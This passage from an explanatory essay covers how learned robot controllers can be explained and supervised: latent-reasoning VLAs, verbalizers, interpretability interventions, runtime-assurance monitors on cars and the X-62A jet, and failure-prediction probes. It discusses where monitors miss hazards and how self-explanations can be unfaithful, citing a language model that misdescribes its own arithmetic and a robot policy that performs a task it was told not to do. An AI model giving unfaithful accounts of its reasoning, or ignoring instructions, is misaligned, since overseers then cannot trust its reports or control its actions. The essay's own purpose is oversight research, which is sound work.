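Google DeepMind kept the division between reasoning and movement in its next system. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model that plans, directs a separate action model and tracks progress until the task is done. The action model now controls an entire humanoid, including its legs. Tasks can last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

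Parada writes that the system enables robots to "reason through every movement". If that means written reasoning, it cannot mean a sentence for every motor command at rates close to Helix's, but it could mean a short text for every decision, since 300 decisions in five minutes leaves one second for each. The announcement does not specify whether instructions still pass between the models as sentences, or whether the action model still writes thoughts before it moves.

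| System | Text | What passes to the layer that moves the robot | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix 02 | Instructions to the robot | Latents | What the robot had to do |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | The orchestrator's reasoning, its instructions and the VLA's thoughts | Sentences | The current step, the rough movement, and often which model made a mistake |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Conversation with the user and the reasoning model's plans | Directions in an unspecified form | The plan and its progress, and each instruction if they are still sentences |

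### Moving the reasoning out of text

In 2026 several groups made robots faster or more capable by replacing written reasoning with latents. *Fast-ThinkAct* (Huang, Man et al., 2026) starts from a type of robot model that writes about 250 tokens before it acts, which would take two and a half seconds at 100 tokens a second. The new model generates six latents instead.

The new model cuts delay by 89.3 per cent compared with ThinkAct-7B, an earlier model that writes its reasoning, making it about nine times as fast. Some of this gain comes from using a smaller network, but it is still seven times as fast as a version of ThinkAct with the same 3 billion parameters. It also succeeded slightly more often than ThinkAct on simulated two-armed tasks, at 65.7 per cent against 62.4 on the easier setting and 26.4 against 24.7 on the harder one. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) likewise moves a robot's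 written reasoning into latents to reduce the delay.

Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, object to text for a different reason. They argue that it is too coarse for control, because a step such as "first complete subtask 1" has to cover many successive movements and gives little guidance about the next one. Their model computes up to two latent "thoughts" and uses them to plan 16 actions, without ever turning them into words. They report a gain in success rather than speed. On a simulated test that altered the objects, layouts and tasks, average success rose from 58 per cent with a leading VLA to 64 per cent with their model. When the test changed where the objects were, success rose from 26.8 to 39.3 per cent.

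Like language, the latents are meant to be something that others can check and use. So during training, a second copy of the network has to predict the right actions from the first copy's latents. This check is fairly lenient because the second copy is a running average of the first, and two networks so closely related could share a code that no person or unrelated network could interpret. Passing the check is evidence that the latents help to produce good movements, but it does not give a supervisor anything to read.

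### Putting latents into words

Huang and colleagues try to keep the speed of latents without giving up explanations. A small language model, which they call a verbalizer, learns to turn the six latents into text. Its training examples come from a larger system's written reasoning, or more precisely from a "teacher" network that writes several texts for each situation and receives a score for each. Let *z* be the latents, *τ⁺* the text with the highest score and *τ⁻* the text with the lowest. Training increases

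log [p(τ⁺ | z) / p(τ⁺)] − log [p(τ⁻ | z) / p(τ⁻)]

Here p(τ) is the probability that the verbalizer produces a text τ without the latents, and p(τ | z) is the probability that it produces the same text with them. The latents must therefore make the better text more likely relative to the worse one. This precaution is sensible because a language model can write fluently about a robot picking up a glass without any information about what the robot is doing.

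But the formula contains no term for the robot's movement. To move the arm, the network uses the latents to compute five points along the gripper's intended path. A separate action model then uses the network's internal record of those points, together with the state of the robot. The words come from another branch:

latents → intended path → movement

latents → verbalizer → words

The robot can run with the verbalizer switched off. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer sometimes produces "plausible but inaccurate descriptions", and add that this does not affect the robot's actions. That is a drawback for anyone relying on the descriptions, because a false one would not show up in the robot's performance. The published example of translated reasoning answers a question about whether a robot in a video had picked up a glass, so it describes what happened rather than explaining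 a movement the model itself was making.

Translated words can be faithful without causing the movement, but only if the latents contain the reason the words express and the movement depends on that part of the latents. Experiments on models that answer questions, rather than control robots, show that neither condition can be taken for granted.

*CALR* (2026) tested one such model by altering its latents. Removing or randomising them cut accuracy from 0.43 to 0.01, but replacing them with latents from a different question only reduced it to 0.42. The model needed latents of the right general kind but made almost no use of their question-specific content. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested four models that reason about images and found, for each one, at least one uninformative replacement for the latents that left accuracy roughly the same. A fluent translation of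 latents like these could be a convincing account of reasoning that had no influence on the answer.

Other designs do better. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) reports that the decoded text contained all the expected intermediate results, in the right order, on about half the questions. The paper also tested pairs of questions that differed in one intermediate value. The text usually contained the changed value, and the answer followed the decoded reasoning far more often than in the comparison models. This is encouraging, but the tests depend on knowing the expected intermediate results in advance, and there is no such list for how a robot should reach for a cup.

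A robot's latents would need their own test. Suppose they translate as "pick up the cup because it is dirty". An engineer could replace them with latents that translate as "pick up the plate because it is dirty", leave the scene unchanged, and see which object the arm reaches for. If it still reaches for the cup, the translation does not describe what controls the arm. If it reaches for the plate, the translation has probably captured the choice of object, but not necessarily the reason. To test the reason, the engineer would have to clean the cup, run the robot again without replacing its latents, and see whether it left the cup alone.

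Engineers can also learn something from latents without translating them. Wu, Matsushima and Ota plotted their model's latents while a robot sorted clothes. When someone threw a pair of green socks from the left side of the table to the right, the latents shifted from the pattern for socks on the left towards the one for socks on the right. In another run, people threw irrelevant objects onto the table, and the latents hardly changed until the green socks arrived. The researchers knew what to look for because they had thrown the socks themselves. If the latents had changed suddenly for no visible reason, the plot would have shown that something had changed inside the network, but not what.

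## Drone racing and table tennis: fast policies without language

A humanoid robot's latents come from a network that has learned language, so engineers can at least try to translate them. The networks that race drones and play table tennis need no language, and some of them now beat very good human opponents. If a spectator asks why one of these machines took a gate so wide or returned the ball to the left, there is no stated reason to check, so someone else has to supply the explanation.

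### A drone and a table-tennis robot

Researchers call the network that turns measurements into commands a policy. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues described Swift, the first drone to beat champion-level human pilots. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues explain in *MonoRace* (2026) that Swift's policy set the drone's total thrust and rotation rates, the same commands a human pilot gives. In their own drone, also called MonoRace, the policy controls each of the four motors directly.

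In April 2025 the drone MonoRace won an independently organised competition in Abu Dhabi, where it knocked out three world-champion pilots in a row. Its best official time for two laps was 16.59 seconds, and no human pilot in the knockout finished in under 19 seconds. The results list no finishing time for any of the three pilots in the heats they lost to MonoRace, or for MonoRace in the final, so avoiding a crash mattered as well as speed. Another drone, described in *On Your Own* (2025), outperformed professional pilots in an arena with measuring equipment and was competitive with a champion in an arena without it.

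Sony's table-tennis robot, Ace, holds a racket on an arm with eight joints. Its cameras follow the logo on the ball to measure spin, as Euronews' *Meet Ace* (2026) reports. In April 2025 it won three of five matches against elite players but lost both matches against professionals, according to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*. A year later it had beaten seven of the eight professionals listed in Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026), including Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the world in women's singles. However, five of the nine sessions were internal tests without outside umpires.

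| | MonoRace | Ace |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One camera taking 90 images a second, and motion sensors | Nine ordinary cameras, and three that register only changes in brightness |
| What software works out for the policy | The drone's position, orientation and movement | The ball's position, speed and spin |
| What the policy controls | Four motors | Eight joints |
| Rate of control | 500 times a second | 1,000 times a second |
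| Training | Trial and error in simulation, with the drone's physical properties varied at random | Trial and error in simulation, starting from situations recorded in human play |

The figures for Ace's sensors and control rate come from Sony AI's *Ace Research Project*. MonoRace's policy has only three layers of 64 neurons. At its top speed of 28 metres a second, the drone flies less than 6 centimetres between commands. It would fly almost 6 metres while a language model wrote a 20-token sentence at 100 tokens a second.

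Suppose a racing drone takes a gate wide. Without any text from the drone, an engineer could explain the turn in at least three ways:

| Source of the explanation | Possible answer | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| What training rewarded | Crashes cost points | Retrain with a smaller penalty |
| Varying the situation in a simulator | A rival was close on the inside | Move the rival and run the policy again |
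| Activity inside the network | A feature linked to crowded gates was active | Suppress the feature and run the policy again |

### What training rewarded

MonoRace was trained to finish in the shortest possible time, with penalties for crashing and for not looking at the gates. The second penalty may well explain why the drone keeps its camera pointed at a gate. *SkyDreamer* (2025), which describes another racing drone, criticises such rewards for introducing a human bias.

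This sort of reason can be faithful, and engineers can test it by retraining the same network without the penalty. If the drone then points its camera elsewhere, the reason is true. But the penalty was the same at every gate, so it can explain a habit but not why the drone banked more steeply at the fourth gate on one lap than on the next.

Training also produces unintended habits. Ace tends to hit the ball sooner after the bounce than people do, even when moving back from the table would work better. In Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), its lead engineer, Peter Dürr, says that this "just emerged" and that the team doesn't particularly like it. Explaining an early hit by saying that Ace was trying to win the point would use the training objective to justify a stroke that may have made winning less likely.

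Sony AI later added a reward for moving early into a good hitting position. Miu Hirano, an Olympic silver medallist who lost to the newer version, noticed that it moved quickly and stopped before hitting, which made its shots hard to predict. The new reward probably contributed to this, but Sony AI also enlarged the network, fitted more powerful motors and trained on harder shots. Only testing a version without the reward would show how much difference it made.

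### Varying the situation

A simulator can help explain a single turn. The engineer loads the recorded situation, changes one thing, and compares the policy's commands in the two cases. If a rival was two metres away, she can move it further off in small steps until the commands change. She might conclude, "The drone went wide because a rival was within three metres." This can be a faithful reason even though the drone did not produce it. McLeod and colleagues used the same method on footballers by altering the ball's flight in virtual reality.

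This explanation would always be false for MonoRace, which cannot detect other drones. In a four-drone race, it caught up with slower drones and flew into one. If it had missed by a few centimetres, a commentator might have mistaken the miss for good judgement.

The MonoRace team explained one real crash by rerunning its position-tracking software on the flight data. In a steep dive between two gates, hard acceleration and vibration had pushed the drone's accelerometer past its limit, and the drone hit the lower gate. For the rerun, the team replaced the faulty readings with accelerations predicted from a model of the drone. The new estimate correctly showed the drone heading for the gate, whereas the original estimate, which the policy had used to steer, had drifted away from the drone's true path.

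The researchers then used the correction in flight. The policy that won the time trial had completed two of four flights without it and completed all three with it. Seven flights are very few, but they had identified a cause and changed it without needing to interpret the policy.

*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone that does detect its rivals. In five one-on-one races against the five-time Swiss champion Marvin Schaepper, the drone finished every time, while he completed 53 per cent of the course on average. The researchers took four moments from a real overtaking manoeuvre and, in simulation, placed the drone at different points on a plane while keeping its rivals where they were. They then mapped the system's estimate of future reward at each point. The estimate was low near the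 rivals and ahead of them along their likely paths. Geles and colleagues interpret this as anticipation of collisions, and suggest that such maps could help establish responsibility after an accident.

However, the map comes from the critic, a second network that learns to predict reward during training and isn't used in flight. The two networks learned from the same races, so the map is a reasonable guess about what the policy learned, but the policy may steer into places the critic rates badly. Ace's critic would be an even less reliable guide, because in training it received perfect information that the policy never has. The engineer could test the policy directly by giving it the altered positions and recording its commands. For this drone, the engineer would also have to restore the policy's memory of the preceding moments, because that memory affects its commands.

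The method can find a cause only if the simulator contains it. MonoRace's simulator predicted completion times well but predicted crashes poorly, because it did not reproduce the vision system's errors. On ten flights, interference around the camera cable corrupted between 8 and 75 per cent of the images. An engineer could move the gates in the simulator repeatedly and still not discover that the cable had caused a strange turn.

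### Finding and changing features inside a network

The third approach is to look for activity inside the network that corresponds to something meaningful. VLAs are convenient for this because they are built from models trained on language, and some of their internal features can be matched to words. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for neurons linked to ideas such as "slow" and "high". In one part of each layer, the output is a weighted sum:

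output = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ

Each *w* is a fixed list of numbers, and each *f* is the current activity of one neuron, which depends on the image and the instruction. The lists have the same form as the signal the network uses to choose its next token, so the researchers could see which words each list made more likely. They selected groups of neurons whose words suggested a particular kind of movement and held those neurons' activity at a fixed value while the robot worked.

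In simulation, the researchers ran OpenVLA on ten long tasks, ten times for each setting. The arm moved 28 per cent further on average when they kept the "fast" neurons active than when they kept the "slow" ones active. They then tested another model, π₀-FAST, on a real arm that carried soft toys, with ten runs per condition. The "low" neurons produced the lowest carrying height and the "slow" neurons the slowest commanded movements, but "high" and "fast" made little difference. Activating random neurons had little effect, and adding a word such as "low" to the instruction had less effect than activating the matching neurons. The arm did not actually slow down in the speed test, because it carried out only the unaltered commands while the researchers calculated what the altered network would have commanded.

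The experiment shows that these neurons can influence movement, but the robot's slow movements may have another cause when no one is intervening. To support a stated reason, the researchers would need to find the neurons active during an ordinary slow movement, switch them off, and see the arm speed up. Even then the label could be misleading, since Häon and colleagues warn that a "slow" group might mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

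Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, switched off individual features in a robot policy. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the policy's activity as a short list of active features, and picked features whose activity changed at recurring events, such as grasping or releasing an object. Silencing these one at a time cut OpenVLA's average success rate from 68.0 to 48.8 per cent, while silencing random features left it at 68.7.

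The robot evidently needs those features, but their meaning is unclear, because silencing them hurt performance about as much on tasks the researchers had not selected them for. In a different model, π₀.₅, amplifying either of two features by 50% made the robot lift a bowl 6 or 7 centimetres higher, and it still completed every attempt. "Lift higher" seems a fair name for both features, but one came from the random comparison group.

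In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded π₀.₅'s internal activity during one task and inserted it while the robot was viewing a different scene with a different instruction. In 99.6 per cent of 1,968 simulated episodes, the robot followed the path from the recorded task. The inserted activity would be better translated as "go to these coordinates" than as "pick up this object", though both are plausible readings of the simulated result. In tests on a real arm, they moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres, and the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, closing on empty air or on whatever block was there. Without the insertion, the arm went to the object's new position, so "because the toy was there" could still be a faithful reason for an ordinary grasp.

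A network may also contain information that it does not use. Grant and colleagues used a model's internal activity to identify the kind of instruction it had received, with over 99 per cent accuracy, even where the instruction made little difference to its behaviour. When they told π₀.₅ not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs. A supervisor could have seen an accurate display of what the network had registered and still have learned nothing about why the arm moved.

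A lack of effect also doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant. Removing a single feature changed nothing in 28 to 92 per cent of the combinations tested, probably because several features carried the same information. Some kinds of supervision don't require knowing causes, though. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) searches 500 robot runs for features associated with success or failure, and such a feature might give a useful warning even if it didn't contribute to the failure.

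Häon and colleagues' method matches neurons to words in a model's vocabulary, so it would not work on MonoRace's policy, which has no vocabulary. An engineer might find a neuron that becomes active before every sharp turn, but she would have to name it herself.

### Nine named shots

One part of Ace's play is easier to describe because its policy receives a skill as an extra input. The nine skills combine three directions (left, middle and right) with three kinds of spin (backspin, topspin and "free"). The system selects a skill for each shot, and the policy then computes how to move the joints.

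"Ace was aiming left with topspin" therefore refers to a specific input, the selected skill. An engineer can look it up, change it to "right with backspin", replay the same incoming ball in the simulator, and see whether the stroke changes. MonoRace has no comparable input, so a phrase such as "taking the inside line" is an onlooker's summary of several hundred sets of motor commands.

The selected skill doesn't explain why Ace aimed left. Sony samples the skills to add variety and make Ace less predictable. If the sampling ignores where the opponent is standing, the faithful reason is that the system happened to draw "left". A spectator would probably look for a tactical reason, such as Hirano standing too far to the other side, but that explanation would then be false even if it fit the rally. Hirano said she normally works out what an opponent is thinking but could not do this with Ace,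 which may have had no tactical reason for its choice of direction.

If a robot chose its shots using a record of the opponent's mistakes, the explanation "I aimed at her backhand because she had missed three shots there" could be faithful, and an engineer could test it by editing the record. But the name of a shot would still leave out much of the stroke. For example, hitting early is not one of Ace's nine skills, so the selected skill doesn't show whether Ace hit early.

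### Adding a narrator afterwards

Sony could add a language model that watches Ace play and explains each shot. Its explanations would probably sound convincing, but a study of how a language model does arithmetic suggests that the added model could easily learn to give false ones.

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's 2025 summary of its research, describes how its model Claude adds numbers such as 36 and 59. The model uses two paths at once. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other works out the last digit, which must be 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, only 95 fits. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described the method children learn at school, in which you add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the one.

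Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding. Its training rewarded it for predicting both the sums and the explanations, and nothing required the explanations to match its method. The catchers who said they watched for the top of the ball's flight made a similar mistake, giving a familiar account of a process that works differently.

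A narrator for Ace would be further from the process it describes, because a separate network would be making the movements. Suppose it learns from coaches and commentators. If *v* is a video of a shot and *e* is a person's explanation of it, training increases

log p(e | v)

This formula does not include Ace's policy. A narrator with a perfect score would give the same explanation as a good commentator. If Ace aimed left, the commentator would mention where Hirano was standing, so the narrator would too, whether or not the policy used that information. Giving the narrator access to the selected skill or the policy's internal activity would not solve this problem by itself, because the narrator would still score best by agreeing with the commentator.

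To encourage faithful reasons, the score has to depend on what the policy would have done in other situations. Training could work like this:

1. The narrator explains a recorded shot.
2. A tester changes something in the simulator, such as the opponent's position, the ball's spin or the selected skill.
3. A second model reads the explanation and a description of the changed situation, and predicts the new stroke.
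4. The policy plays the changed shot, and the narrator scores more the closer the prediction was.

If *x′* is the changed situation and *r* is the second model's prediction, training would reduce

‖r(e, x′) − policy(x′)‖

If a narrator attributed the shot to Hirano's position, the second model would predict a different shot when she moved, and the narrator would lose points if Ace still aimed left. It would score higher by saying that the system had selected "left", because changing that selection changes the stroke.

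The tester should choose the changes, because otherwise the narrator could rely on safe statements such as "Ace swung because a ball was coming". Some changes should make no difference to the stroke, so that the narrator also loses points for naming irrelevant causes. A narrator trained this way would still be an outside observer, but experiments would have corrected its theories, much as they corrected researchers' theories about catching.

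A narrator trained in simulation would also inherit the simulator's faults. Sony found that its physics model overestimated air resistance on very fast shots, so a narrator trained with that model could have learned the wrong explanation for Ace's returns of the hardest smashes. And if a faulty cable corrupted Ace's images during a match, a narrator trained only on changes in position, spin and skill would probably give one of those as the cause. Engineers could add sensor faults to the training and reward the narrator for saying that it could not identify the cause, but they would have to anticipate those faults.

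## Safety limits enforced by a separate controller

A system can keep a machine within its limits without working out why the machine moved as it did, which a narrator for Ace would have to do. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up, and it recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

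An unconscious pilot can't give reasons, and the system didn't require any. It would have done the same for a pilot who had misread his altimeter or was diving on purpose, because it used only the location of the ground, the jet's motion and the room needed to pull up.

### How the backup takes over

Engineers call this runtime assurance. With a learned controller in place of the pilot, it works like this:

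1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as holding the present speed.
2. A monitor uses a model of the machine to predict the state that this command would lead to a moment later.
3. If a simpler backup controller could still keep the machine within its limits from that state, the monitor passes the command on unchanged.
4. Otherwise, the backup's command goes to the motors instead.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule as a formula. If *x′* is the predicted state and *S* the set of safe states, then

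command sent = learned controller's command, if x′ is in S

command sent = backup's command, otherwise

The design goes back to Simplex, a 1990s architecture for controlling industrial processes. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the backup in Simplex as a controller that engineers certify in advance to keep the process in a safe region. The backup doesn't have to do the task well, so a car's backup can simply brake to a halt. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its backup might circle in clear airspace, and a spacecraft's might move to a safe orbit.

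None of these steps involves looking inside the learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a more complex controller therefore doesn't make the safety proof harder, and that engineers don't have to repeat the proof when they retrain the controller. The same monitor could supervise a controller with 64 neurons or one with 7 billion parameters. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers should still have some confidence in the learned controller itself.

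### How much room a car needs to stop

A machine can be within its limits and already be doomed. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet. The safe set therefore has to leave out states from which a crash is unavoidable. Engineers often define it with a function *h* of the machine's state *x*, such that the state is safe when

h(x) ≥ 0

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, let *d* be the distance to the obstacle, *v* the speed, *τ* the reaction time of the braking system and *b* the deceleration under full braking. The car travels vτ before the brakes act and v²/2b while they slow it, so the distance it has to spare is

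h = d − vτ − v²/2b

At 20 metres a second (72 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 10 metres to react and 25 to brake. If the obstacle is 50 metres away, h is 15 metres. At half the speed, the car would need about 11 metres to stop.

To keep h from becoming negative, it is enough that h never falls when it is zero. A monitor that applied only this rule could let the car race towards the obstacle and then brake hard at the last safe moment. Control barrier functions, a more recent method, also limit how fast h may fall before it gets there:

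dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here *γ* is a positive number that the engineer chooses. With γ at 1 per second, h may fall by at most 20 metres a second when the car has 20 metres to spare, by 5 when it has 5, and not at all when it has none. For the braking car, the condition becomes a ceiling on the acceleration *a*:

a ≤ (γh − v) / (τ + v/b)

This is what the two methods would require of the car at 20 metres a second:

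| Distance to obstacle | Distance to spare (h) | Barrier condition | Simplex switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 m | 50 m | No restriction in practice | None |
| 55 m | 20 m | Hold speed or slow down | None |
| 45 m | 10 m | Brake at 3.3 m/s² or more | None |
| 35 m | 0 m | Brake at 6.7 m/s² or more | Brake at the full 8 m/s² |

Both columns depend on the assumed deceleration. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 60 metres to stop. A Simplex monitor set for a dry road would not brake until the obstacle was 35 metres away, and the car would hit it at about 51 km/h. If the engineer always assumed a wet road, the monitor would brake 25 metres too early whenever the road was dry.

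The monitor doesn't depend on what the car writes. Alpamayo-1.5 hit simulated pedestrians when its text included the false statement that the road was clear. A monitor that received none of the text and measured the distance to the pedestrians with its own sensor could have braked in time.

### Learned agents in a fighter jet

The best-known test of this approach with learned controllers used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 in which the US Air Force Test Pilot School tries out experimental control systems. Developers working for DARPA, the US defence research agency, first uploaded their AI agents to it in December 2022, according to the agency's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The agents had learned to dogfight by trial and error in simulation.

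The aircraft has had a system of "safety trips" since the late 1990s. The Air Current reports that the system monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. The school did not change this system when it installed new computers for the agents. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip things "still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better". The dogfights also had their own limits. In *Autonomy for the World*, Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied agents, lists a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a separation of at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft.

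In 2023 the agents flew dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. At that speed, it takes just over a second to cover 2,000 feet. The safety pilots could switch off the agent at any time but never did during the dogfights.

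That is a good result, but it doesn't count automatic trips, which can disconnect an agent without anyone touching a switch. Engineers also screened the agents in simulation before they flew, so the safe flights don't show how well the trips would contain a bad agent. The trips did make testing much faster. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the team could change an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours. Over 21 test flights, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

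In September 2024 the same aircraft carried a gentler system, which Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. It mixes two commands instead of switching between them:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The backup was a level turn through 180 degrees. The weight λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit and rises to 1 at the limit itself:

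λ = e^(−βh), for h ≥ 0

The constant *β* sets how late the backup comes in. The researchers tested the backup system with a human pilot, not a learned agent. They told the pilot to try to break the limits, which were a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a boundary on the map and a maximum of 4 g. In 14 tests he never crossed the altitude limits or the boundary. The aircraft exceeded 4 g by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. It also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against the floor, and the system began to intervene well above the floor.

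A human pilot trying to cross a boundary is a demanding test, but a learned agent may find combinations of commands that no pilot would try. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a related filter to a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) argues that a continuous handover, which mixes commands, is hard to verify, and that Simplex is a better choice for machines with little time or computing power.

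### Robots near people

A robot working beside people has to brake in time even when they are moving towards it. Where it has to stop before a person can reach it, engineers calculate the separation distance from how fast both can move and how long the robot takes to react and stop. If the person's speed isn't measured, they usually assume 1.6 metres a second. ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, does not set a single distance for all robots.

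Suppose a robot arm moves towards someone at 1 metre a second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then takes 0.4 seconds to stop. In that half-second, the person can walk 0.8 metres towards it. The arm moves 0.1 metres before it starts to brake and another 0.2 metres while braking. The minimum safe distance is therefore 1.1 metres, plus margins for measurement error and for a hand that reaches in before the sensor registers it.

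This is harder with a humanoid, because cutting its power would make it fall, possibly onto the person. Its backup therefore has to keep it balanced. In Helix 02, the balancing layer is a learned network, not the simple, certified controller that Simplex requires.

Google DeepMind has given part of this job to a learned model. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume once the area is clear. Parada describes stopping when someone comes too close as a key requirement of the standards for robots that work with people. A laser scanner connected to a brake behaves similarly, but its controller compares a measured distance with a stored number. The scanner can fail, for instance if dirt covers the lens, but engineers can list such faults and test for them. Gemini Robotics ER 2 judges from video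 whether a person is too close, and nobody can list in advance all the images it will misjudge.

The model's scores on other video tasks give some idea of its reliability. It identified which fifth of a task a robot had reached with 57.4 per cent accuracy, and its estimates of when an event happened were off by 0.96 seconds on average. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers about 1.5 metres in that time, although the error doesn't measure how quickly the model notices people. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model's official description, tells users not to rely on it for safety-critical work.

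A learned judge is still worth having because it can respond to hazards that a scanner cannot measure. A scanner can detect a child's hand but not the boiling water in the cup that the robot is about to give the child. Google DeepMind's new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, includes tests of whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when it is unsure. The judge should be able to trigger additional stops but never cancel one that the scanner has triggered.

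### Predicting failure from a robot's internal states

A monitor can also track the network's internal activity instead of the machine. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, VLA-TuG, to read a VLA's internal activity and score at each moment how likely the robot is to fail. They trained it only on the part of each failed run before the mistake, because they reasoned that recordings from after a mistake train a detector to recognize what failure looks like once it is too late.

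The detector's score is the share of failures it caught before or as they happened, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 per cent. A detector that raised the alarm at the start of randomly chosen runs would score 20 per cent.

| Test | Tasks it had trained on | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, ten long tasks (π₀.₅) | 75.1 | 47.9 |
| Simulation, new combinations of familiar elements | 67.0 | 47.0 |
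| Simulation, a skill missing from training | 67.8 | 39.0 |
| Real robot | 47.6 | 25.8 |

VLA-TuG beat the other detectors on new tasks in four of six settings. For a missing skill, it scored 39.0, compared with 30.1 for the strongest earlier detector of its kind. But on a new task with a real robot, where a warning would matter most, it did only slightly better than chance.

The researchers also set a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum rate of timely detection, and looked for an alarm threshold that would meet both. In 4 to 7 of 14 simulated trials, depending on the targets, the method reported that it could not find one, which is useful to know before putting a robot to work. Where it did find a threshold, both targets held in every trial on familiar tasks, but on new tasks the false-alarm target held in only 40 to 86 per cent of those trials.

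Depending on the targets, at least 58 to 71 per cent of alarms should be genuine. This figure would be much lower for a reliable robot. If *π* is the share of runs that fail, *β* now the share of failures the detector catches and *α* the share of successful runs that set it off, then

share of alarms that are genuine = πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

If an alarm goes off in 60 per cent of failing runs (β) and 30 per cent of successful runs (α), two-thirds of alarms are genuine when half of all runs fail. When only one run in twenty fails, about one alarm in ten is genuine. People who get nine false alarms for every real one will probably start to ignore them.

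VLA-TuG also predicts the likely type of failure, such as a bad grasp. In one demonstration, it predicted that a gripper would miss a toy mushroom, and the robot succeeded after a correction. Podolinsky and colleagues did not measure how often such corrections work. A label such as "bad grasp" is a forecast of what will go wrong and does not identify what caused the movement.

### What the limits leave out

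Runtime assurance can keep a machine above a given altitude or a given distance from a person without any explanation from its controller, but it covers only the hazards that someone has specified. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the agents consistently beat human pilots in early simulations that had no rule against overloading the airframe. Engineers added one before the live flights. In early flights, pilots also found that the agents closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, so Shield AI added a constraint to the training. In both cases, people knew what a fighter jet should not do, but they have much less experience of what a humanoid robot should not do in a kitchen.

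The monitor also needs an accurate estimate of the machine's position. MonoRace hit a gate after its software's estimate of the drone's path became inaccurate. A barrier condition using the same faulty estimate might have shown that the drone was a safe distance from the gate. Giving the monitor its own sensors reduces this risk, provided the same vibration or glare doesn't affect both sets.

Stopping can also be dangerous. A car that brakes for a plastic bag on a motorway may be hit from behind, and if a robot freezes while holding a hot pan, someone else has to take the pan from it. Engineers can make a monitor less cautious to avoid needless stops, but it will then sometimes intervene too late.

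Some harmful acts don't come near any physical limit. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026, agents flying the X-62A used an infrared sensor to intercept other aircraft 27 times in eight flights. An agent could intercept the wrong aircraft while obeying every limit on altitude, force and separation. A kitchen robot could pour bleach into a soup with a slow, steady arm. A failure detector might not catch this either, because it checks for signs that the robot will fail at its task, and the robot may be carrying out the wrong task successfully.

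A stated goal helps here because if the agent names its target before it turns, a supervisor has time to compare that target with the orders. Gemini Robotics 1.5 uses written instructions, so if one part of the robot sends another "pour the white bottle into the pan", a person or a second model could block the instruction before the arm moves. This works only if the stated goal controls the action, and engineers would have to check that with an intervention test.

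A stated goal can also help set the limits. A robot that writes "carrying boiling soup" could trigger a lower speed limit for its arms. But it should not be able to raise the limit by writing that the pan is empty, because the pan might be full.

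## Crash recorders and fleet records in place of testimony

Safety limits don't prevent every crash, and after a crash someone has to find out what happened. If a person was driving, the driver is the obvious witness, but some drivers who had a foot on the accelerator sincerely report that they were pressing the brake.

### Drivers who were sure they had braked
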